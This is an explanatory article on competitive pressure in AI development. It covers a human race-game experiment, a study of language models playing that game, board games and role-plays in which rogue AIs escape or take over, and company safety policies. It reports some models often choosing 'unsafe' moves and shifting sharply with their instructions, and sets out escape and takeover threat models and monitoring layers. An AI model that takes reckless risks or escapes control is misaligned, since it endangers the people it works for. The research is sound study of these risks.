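*both always safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59*

*both always unsafe: (50 + 9 × 2) × (1 − maximum risk) = 68 × (1 − maximum risk)*

The table adds the cases in which only one of them is safe.

| Player and rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
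| Unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, two safe players do much better. At those levels, a player who had to pick one approach for the whole race would stay safe if the rival did, which makes the game a stag hunt. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only between about 13 and 51 percent, and the experiment didn't test any level in that range.

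Real players can change their approach during the race, which makes it harder for both to stay safe. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that one move carries a risk of less than 7 percent and raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 103.

A player can also do better by losing than by tying. Suppose the maximum is 90 percent and the rival always plays unsafe. A player who starts safe and then plays unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps about 16.6 points, while one who plays unsafe from the start ties and expects 6.8.

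### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 completed the study, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes' work, plus a bonus of up to £5. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

The researchers had *preregistered* their main hypotheses, publishing them before collecting the data. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's attitude to risk to help predict their moves. To measure this attitude, they had each person choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

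The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. The true difference could be up to about six percentage points in either direction, but even that would be small, given that the higher maximum cuts the expected payoff for two always-unsafe players from 27 points to 7. Players who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe.

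Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent level after seeing the first results. Players at this level chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison. But they took part later, and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the players at the 60 percent level. The difference in unsafe moves was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the pairing of players.

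The researchers also looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round on. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. After accounting for the player's own last move and position, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe (a coefficient of 0.863). That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 70 percent. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later, but this link was weaker.

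These findings are *exploratory*, meaning the researchers chose what to look for after seeing the data. Anyone who checks enough patterns will find some that arose by chance, so these findings need a new experiment to confirm them. The tendency to follow a rival is the most credible, because it was significant in all four versions of the main analysis that included it and because people also often copy their opponents in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

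The size of the apparent copying effect is less certain. In the most detailed version, the coefficient was 0.607. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, it fell to 0.282, just short of statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that settled into unsafe play early and stayed there.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four types of player. When players reliably copy whoever earns more, the model predicts almost constant unsafe play at 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent, which is very different from what people did. Its predictions come closer when copying is nearly random. At the best-fitting setting, a player who sees another earning 10 points more has only a 52 percent chance of copying them. The model can describe the results, but it gives little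 reason to think that people learned to play the more profitable strategies.

### Falling behind

The study's title claims more than its evidence supports. In the most detailed analysis, a player who was one step behind had about a third higher odds of playing unsafe than one who was level (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead), which would raise an even chance to 57 percent. This applies only when both players had just played safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048, against the usual limit of 0.05). When the researchers left out each player's first move, the p-value rose to 0.113. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to play unsafe again.

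It is hard to measure how a player's position in the race affects their choices in this game, because unsafe moves put players ahead. The leaders therefore include many people who were playing unsafe anyway, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would avoid this problem.

Sport provides better evidence that people who are slightly behind take more risks. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters in major championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters must announce each weight before they try it, and a heavier weight carries a greater risk of failure. Lifters in sixth place announced about 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. This extra risk shrank further down the ranking and disappeared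 below 17th place.

If AI companies behave in the same way, a company just behind the leader is more likely to cut corners than one with little hope of catching up. Close races can also be the most dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But a failed lift mainly harms the lifter. The pattern also may not hold in every contest. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams and found no support for the theory that those behind take more risks in the final stage.

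### Language models in the same race

Companies increasingly hand work to AI agents, which might make such choices differently from people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against copies of itself. The researchers compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

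In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, while the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The next table shows how people and five of the models responded to the maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

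| Unsafe moves | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the change in the maximum. It almost always played unsafe when the maximum was 10 percent and almost never at the two higher levels. These choices are the most profitable for two players who make the same moves. But Opus 5 only raced against a copy of itself, so the races don't show whether it would have kept playing safe against a rival that played unsafe.

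People and models can also behave differently even when their averages are similar. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the records into 11 common patterns of play. People's records included all 11, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. The human sample contained hundreds of different people, while each model's sample contained one system playing repeatedly, so greater variety among people is expected. A company that used many copies of one model to make decisions might still lose some of the variety it would get from a group of people.

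Instructions affected the models far more than attitudes to risk affected people. In another test, the researchers varied how they described each company's executive to the model, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Whoever writes an AI agent's instructions may therefore strongly influence how much risk it takes.

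A model can also make a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, Qwen's play could depend on which letter stood for safe. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, and those models may understand the game better. But most of the seven are small or inexpensive, so they are a poor guide to how the strongest models would play.

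GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played 180 races with three, four or five companies.

| Unsafe moves | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

More competitors didn't steadily increase unsafe play. But adding companies also changed the payoffs, because they all split the same total income. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 0.33 points per round when there are three companies, breaks even when there are four, and loses 0.2 points when there are five. So the experiment can't separate the effect of having more rivals from the effect of making safety less profitable.

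Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20 percent). When the researchers described the executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, with 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues think the reversal may have occurred because unsafe moves had put the most unsafe players in the lead. They conclude that safe play isn't a fixed property of a model and that their findings apply only to the models and instructions they tested.

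### From players to companies

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment can't show how well such policies would work, because everyone in it faced a rival under the same rules. Some of the unsafe play may have had little to do with the race, since an unsafe move also earned more in each round. A comparison with players who had the same payoffs in each round but no prize to compete for would help separate the desire to win the race from the desire to earn more each round.

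The stakes were also tiny. An unsafe move earned less than 3 pence extra, apart from its effect on who won. Most studies have found that larger stakes don't strongly affect cooperation, but *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that people who faced several different stakes cooperated less when the stakes were higher. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) also found less cooperation at higher stakes, among game show contestants. This suggests company leaders might race harder than the players did. But they also have far more to lose in a disaster, and neither study included that kind of danger.

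In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players had no reason to fear a rival's setback. The results therefore can't show whether a shared danger would lead people to slow down, as it can with the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The players couldn't talk to each other. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from earlier experiments and found that communication increased cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Written messages had less than half the effect of talking face to face. Role-play exercises such as Intelligence Rising, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), put players around a table. But AI executives have far more reason to mislead each other than strangers in an experiment do. Teesside University's project also aims to study safety agreements, sanctions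 and rewards, which could show whether promises work better when breaking them is punished.

Each participant also decided alone, while companies decide as groups. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, groups usually compete more than individuals do. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, found this again among 398 students, even though group members chose separately and never spoke to each other. Groups may distrust each other more than individuals do, and their members can tell themselves they are competing for their own side's good. An executive can likewise justify cutting safety work as a duty to employees and shareholders.

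In the same experiment, some players had more power than their opponents, meaning more control over their own payoffs or the other side's. These players competed more than those with equal or less power, whether they acted as individuals or as group members. A powerful AI company might therefore keep racing even when its position would allow it to slow down.

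## Board games, computer games and role-play

Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could choose between only two moves. Players in a board game or role-play can often also negotiate, bluff and break promises. These options make the race more lifelike, but also make it harder to tell why players acted as they did.

### Putting the two paths on a board

A board game could show the two-developer example as two tracks leading to the same finish. The capabilities track has 10 spaces and the safety track has 15. Each player picks a track and moves one space per turn, and the first to finish wins. A winner who took the capabilities track must roll a ten-sided die, and everybody loses on a 1, 2, 3 or 4.

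Players could understand the problem without a table of payoffs by counting the spaces and seeing that a rival on the short track would finish five turns ahead of them. After a few games, they would probably also notice that they had all taken the short track and kept losing on the die roll.

The designer of a board game about this race would have to settle questions that real developers can't, such as how long safety work takes, how much risk it removes and whether it ever helps anyone build a stronger system. Players who conclude that safety loses races have learned what follows from the designer's assumptions, but they have no new reason to believe those assumptions. The designer could leave the length of the safety track uncertain by building it from face-down cards, so that players wouldn't know where it ended until they got there.

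That board is imaginary, and the games below represent the choice in other ways. Intelligence Rising, a role-play, has two technology "lanes", but both are for capabilities.

### A shared danger counter in Civilization V

In the computer game Civilization V, players lead rival civilizations from ancient times to the future. In January 2018, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge released a mod, an add-on that changes the game's rules. Players can normally win through science by launching a spaceship. In the mod, they must instead collect enough AI research points to build a superintelligence.

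Every AI research center in the world also raises a shared risk counter, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everybody loses. Safety centers slow the counter, but players get the technology for them long after the technology for AI research. Players can also negotiate AI treaties, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, and pay small independent city-states to build safety labs.

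To see how a shared counter creates a dilemma, suppose two players have five labs each and need 480 research points to win. Each turn, a research lab earns its owner one point and adds one point to the counter, while a safety lab takes one point off the counter. Each player can turn one research lab into a safety lab. The limit of 800 comes from the mod, and the other numbers are made up for this example.

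| | B has a safety lab | B has none |
|---|---|---|
| **A has a safety lab** | Tie on turn 120 | B wins on turn 96 |
| **A has none** | A wins on turn 96 | Everybody loses on turn 80 |

If A would rather lose to B than have everybody lose to a rogue AI, this is a game of chicken, and A should build a safety lab when B doesn't. But people usually play games to win. If a player considers losing to a rival as bad as losing to a rogue AI, going without a safety lab is never the worse choice.

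Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer felt no such pressure, because the reviewer's civilization was so far ahead of its neighbors that it could wait for safety centers. It had no use for militarized AI, which strengthens an army but adds a lot to the counter. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a large lead lets the leader be safe. The reviewer blamed the difficulty level for being a little too easy, so whether there was a race at all depended largely on the difficulty setting.

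Shahar Avin, who managed the project, also learned from playing the game. He told The Verge in *An institute studying 'existential risk' has made a Civilization mod* that a civilization stuck between two aggressive neighbors had trouble controlling AI risk because it was spending its resources on wars. This could be worked out without a game, but it is easy to leave out of a model in which developers divide their resources only between capabilities and safety.

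The reviewer's main objection was that players can see from the counter exactly when disaster will strike, and so can safely go to 799, whereas much of the real danger comes from not knowing. The reviewer admitted, though, that a long game that ended without warning wouldn't be much fun.

Mike Cook, who created the game-designing program Angelina, objected that the mod makes a rogue AI takeover certain unless players prevent it, rather than merely possible. The 2018 post *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* quotes his criticism, including his worry that players would take this message more seriously because it came from Cambridge. Avin acknowledged to MIT Technology Review that the mod could spread fear about AI, but argued that players also see the tools they have for reducing the risk.

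A rule that gave disaster a small chance each turn, rising with the counter, would address both objections. Disaster would no longer strike at a fixed threshold, and careless players would sometimes avoid it by luck.

### Getting stronger before getting safe

In a "press your luck" game, players can keep going for a bigger reward at the risk of losing everything. The AI Launch Game uses this idea for four to eight players, who run companies or academic groups. Each has a program that can improve other programs, including itself. One number represents the program's power and another its safety, and both start at 101. A turn represents a year, in which a player can improve one of the numbers:

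*new value = old value × power / 100*

Early safety work achieves almost nothing under this rule, since a first turn spent on it raises safety only from 101 to 103. Power grows just as slowly at first, but it can reach 986 after seven turns, 9,730 after eight and 947,000 after nine.

A program with a power of 986 can't escape. At 9,730 it has a one-in-six chance each turn of launching itself, after which the player no longer controls it. At 947,000 the chance is one in two, and one more improvement makes escape certain. When a program takes over the world, a die roll decides whether humanity survives. Humanity always survives if the program's safety score is at least a billion, and never does if the score is below 10,000.

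A player who reaches a power of 986 without having done any safety work can start that work immediately or increase the program's power first.

| Power when safety work starts | Turns needed to reach a billion | Chance of an escape before then |
|---|---|---|
| 986 | 8 | 0% |
| 9,730 | 5 | 52% |
| 947,000 | 4 | 79% |

The turns in the table include those spent on increasing power. The fast route takes half as long because a stronger program is much better at safety work, which is also the main argument for postponing such work in real life. The formula gives academic players no reason to invest in safety until just before their programs become dangerous, as the game's designer noticed. If safety work improved at a steady rate instead, players would gain nothing by waiting.

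Companies also have to win customers. A company whose market share drops below 10 percent loses everything to the company with the largest share, so the game's outcome depends on which companies survive as well as on what they choose.

The rules for coordination are fairly weak. Players have up to a minute each turn to discuss whether anyone has launched a program. Academic players must reveal their exact safety scores. Companies may understate theirs but can't exaggerate them, although real companies would be more tempted to exaggerate. Under an optional rule, two-thirds of the players can vote to audit an organization, but everyone who votes for the audit gives up that turn's research, so each player would rather leave the vote to others.

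An academic player who launches a safe program shares the victory with every academic who publicly agreed to the launch, but a company that launches one wins alone. The designer found that the world usually ends badly when players disagree about whether losing to a rival is better than everybody losing. He suggests that players rewrite the rules, for instance by letting an umpire secretly decide where the danger begins. Arguing about which version is realistic may teach them more than playing any one of them.

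### Running a lab

David Abecassis designed the board game *Race to AGI* (2024) as a project for a course on AI governance. Each player plays an American AI lab. The labs compete for prestige and income, which leaves them few resources for controlling their AI or protecting it from theft.

Players must avoid losing control of a rogue AI, being outcompeted by foreign rivals and falling under the control of the US government. Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. A lab that slows down to control its AI gives foreign rivals time to catch up, even if all the players agree to slow down.

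Abecassis took inspiration from Daybreak, a board game that raised $450,015 from 8,977 backers and in which players act as governments working together on climate change. Because Daybreak's players are on the same side, they aren't tempted to leave the solution to others. Abecassis wanted players to feel the competitive pressure on AI labs, which is hard to create in a cooperative game.

In *The Choice Before Us*, a free browser game, a single player builds up a small AI lab until a rival appears. The rival steals resources if the player is too slow, but everyone loses if the player is too fast and neglects alignment. The game's developer, Nick, describes these rules in the post *A browser game about AI safety*. As the AI becomes more powerful, the game's buttons and menus start to malfunction, so the player sees the loss of control in the interface rather than on a counter.

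Late in the game, the player can support or oppose a safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. The pressure to hurry continues even then, because the world now depends on the medicines and materials that the player's AI produces. This is unusual, since in most models of the race a developer without rivals has no reason to hurry.

Nick made the game for a contest that the Future of Life Institute held to promote its essay *Keep the Future Human*. The player wins by building "Tool AI", systems of limited scope that help people without replacing them, in line with the essay's proposals. The game can show players what that solution would look like, but it can't test whether the solution would work, because its designer decided that it does. It also can't test whether the framework would work, because the designer made it catch cheats far more reliably than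 any inspector of real AI projects could promise to.

### How Intelligence Rising works

Avin had the idea for Intelligence Rising after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, where he took part in a three-person role-play about AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. In the first version, players could attempt almost anything and an expert facilitator narrated what happened. The designers later fixed each team's powers and resources, listed the technologies it could develop, and added rules for random events. These changes made sessions more consistent and easier to run.

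A session usually has four to 12 players and takes about four hours. Typically, two teams represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. Players play elected officials, their advisers, chief executives and senior staff. Each round represents two years, and many sessions cover ten to 14 years.

In each round, teams decide how to use their resources. They can act openly or in secret and make deals with each other. The story generally continues until a team develops "radically transformative AI", which changes most of society in ways that people can't practically reverse. A final roll of the dice then helps decide whether that AI is safe.

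Players can cooperate under these rules. In one session, the American team spent six years of game time pushing for an international agreement, and the major players agreed to stop most capabilities research. Meanwhile, China had been making secret moves from the start and had built a powerful advantage in cyber operations.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that the companies in the games usually ended up racing. Company teams stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. The facilitators saw no team delay deployment because of safety concerns.

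Axios reported that governments in the game sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI when they thought they were losing. Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing depends on rivals having this reason to attack. The game's developers said they had become more concerned about such attacks. They also found that misinformation, bias and other problems appeared well before the most powerful AI did, and that the path of AI development varied widely from one game to another.

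Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that political changes in the United States had a large effect on the race. He added that safety could still get attention under an unsympathetic government if players treated it as part of national security.

### How much of the story the rules decide

The designers built the game so that companies would race unless governments stepped in, so when the companies do race, it mainly shows that the rules work as intended. Axios went too far in writing that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

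The companies' behavior toward governments is more informative. The rules reward speed and allow secrecy, but players still have to choose to promise one thing and do another. So many did this that the tactic seems to come easily to people in this position. The games don't show how often real executives use it, since executives can face lawsuits, leaks and angry employees when they get caught.

The strongest result seems to be that no team delayed for safety in any of the 43 games. If each game had given a team a clear chance to delay, the true rate of delay in such games would probably be below about 7 percent. More games would make that estimate more precise for Intelligence Rising, but wouldn't bring it any closer to the rate among AI companies.

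Players also know that the session ends in a few hours and that nobody will die. Deploying a risky system produces an exciting finish, while another round of testing might mean the game ends before anything happens. A team that would hold back in real life could easily deploy the system in the game.

The facilitators also have a lot of influence. Some designed the game, ran the sessions and then wrote the paper about them. A facilitator who expects agreements to fail might unintentionally give players more opportunities to break them. And because the designers kept changing the game, a trend over the years may come from new rules, new players or current events.

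Facilitators could learn more by changing one rule at a time. For example, they might halve the resources that safety research requires in a random half of the sessions, then compare how often companies delayed in each half. If companies still never delayed, the resources required for safety would be a less likely explanation for their haste.

In the browser game *AI Governance Strategy Builder*, players choose policies, institutions and a general view of how dangerous AI is, and the program runs many simulations with random events. The designer's sample policies succeeded 0 percent of the time in "Yudkowsky World", a setting named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Players can try the same policies in a more hopeful setting to see how much of the failure came from the policies rather than the assumed danger.

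### What players learn

The designers don't claim to forecast the future. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox say their game is meant to train people who work on AI to prepare for its social and ethical problems, and to explore possible futures. Nick calls *The Choice Before Us* "not a simulation" and says he sacrificed some realism for fun.

Role-play can be useful even if games make poor predictions. A team planning an AI agreement could use it to look for loopholes, and a loophole that one player finds in one session is worth knowing about even if it never appears again. Intelligence Rising has some advantage over experiments with paid strangers for this purpose, because AI doctoral students and leading AI laboratories have taken part in it.

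If the games are meant to teach, however, there should be evidence that people learn from them. CSER describes surveys before and after Intelligence Rising sessions, observation during play, and assessments by facilitators. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues report only the facilitators' impressions of what players learned. Those impressions may be accurate for the players who spoke up but miss those who were bored or confused. Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tended to lose interest or answer their emails.

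Survey results would also need careful reading, because one of the game's stated purposes is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. If players were more worried after a session, the game would have persuaded them, but they might only have absorbed the designers' opinions. A better test would be to ask players to find the weak points in an unfamiliar AI agreement, and compare their answers with those of people who had spent the same four hours reading about the subject.

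## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

In the simulation game Intelligence Rising, teams playing AI companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own decisions. Real AI companies have put some of their promises into written policies that set out which safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made parts of their policies depend on what their rivals do.

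### Policies with a clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model could open up new routes, it needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

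OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but the framework remained in force. In 2026 OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

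The fourth condition stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each must stay more protective than the other. It doesn't help much against a company with no such policy. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a careless rival releases a comparable model at 20. OpenAI could then drop to 21 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this either, because if criminals can already get what they need from the rival's model, weaker safeguards at OpenAI add little risk.

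In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whether or not other developers did the same. But Anthropic also warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. The company dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

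Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected a rival to be careless, and that kind of expectation can start a race before anyone has cut corners.

Competition wasn't the only reason for the new version. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. A developer with no rivals would face the same problems, though it could wait for a study to finish before training its next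 model.

Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
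| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if it has to |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row describes the situation that the other three rows don't cover, and it is where the model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the greatest danger. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but rivals can't count on a pause because Anthropic has left the decision open.

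The change turned some of the stricter protections Anthropic had planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

### The call to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the danger of automating AI research. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

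The statement's signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who privately worries about the race may not know how many people at rival companies feel the same, and a public list of names makes that clear to everyone.

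Two Anthropic employees resigned in the following weeks. One of them, Jacob Coxon, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned. In it, he proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments.

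Evaluators working inside an AI company let outsiders see whether it is exercising restraint. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, badges, company computers and about the same access as the company's own risk teams. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

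*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes how two firms can slow down without a contract if each quickly sees when the other speeds up. Evaluators could provide that information. But a company might treat its newest model's abilities as sensitive, in which case rivals would learn that it had followed its safety rules but not how fast it was developing AI.

**Common limits remove the gain from defecting.** In the original two-developer example, a developer gains 10 by going fast if its rival is safe, and 30 if its rival is also fast. A penalty of 20 for going fast would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a penalty above 30 would make safety the better choice whatever the rival did. Evaluators matter too, because a penalty of 40 that a regulator imposes on only half of the cheats deters them no more than a penalty of 20 on all of them.

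**An agreement between countries** would extend those limits to developers that American law can't reach. Amodei suggested a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI, and compared it to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles. He thought such an agreement was barely possible.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae objected that this step lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow it down, and that any measure that would slow it down depends on someone else.

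The heads of Anthropic's main American rivals responded within a day. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had proposed that rivals test each other's models before release.

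Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward". In July, he had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. These statements supported a general idea. Of the three, only Altman promised to take one of Amodei's steps, and it was the one that didn't require OpenAI to slow down.

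### Refusals and a lawsuit

President Trump rejected the proposal two days later. He argued that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails could make the United States lose its lead over China, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Vice President JD Vance was milder and acknowledged that AI carries risks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Congress was divided and inactive. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that European governments also said halting AI was not an option.

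China's foreign ministry criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Alberto attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that it appeared in an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The editorial described the essay as a plan to contain China.

Amodei asked for cooperation with China but also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling it advanced chips. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like on those terms. If China accepted a shared limit on the pace of AI development while the chip restrictions remained, it could be agreeing to stay behind. Amodei answers that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, which may persuade Americans but gives China no reason to accept such a limit.

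In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline could help each country learn about failures the other has seen, though it wouldn't slow either one down.

Within a week of the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the complaint relied largely on the executives' public statements of September 12, and also on the employees' statement from July. The plaintiffs accepted that each company could slow down on its own but objected to "collective restraint". They did not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for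 regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Antitrust law normally protects customers from rivals who agree to compete less, and an agreement to limit the pace of AI development would reduce competition on speed. In the two-developer example, an enforceable agreement to stay safe raises each developer's payoff from 30 to 50. If the developers expected lawsuits over the agreement to reduce each payoff by more than 20, they would do better to keep racing.

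Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). He is clearly right about some steps, since a company can invite evaluators in or postpone its own training without asking a rival. Two companies could even match each other's pace without an agreement if each watched the other and responded. But the lawsuit cites public expressions of support as evidence of a deal, so companies may hesitate to say what they would do if a rival slowed down, which is what the rival would need to know in a stag hunt.

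### The accord and what it leaves out

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
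- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Within 17 days of Amodei's proposal, most of the industry's leaders had agreed to some form of the first step in his plan. However, an outside auditor may not have employee-like access or be able to publish freely.

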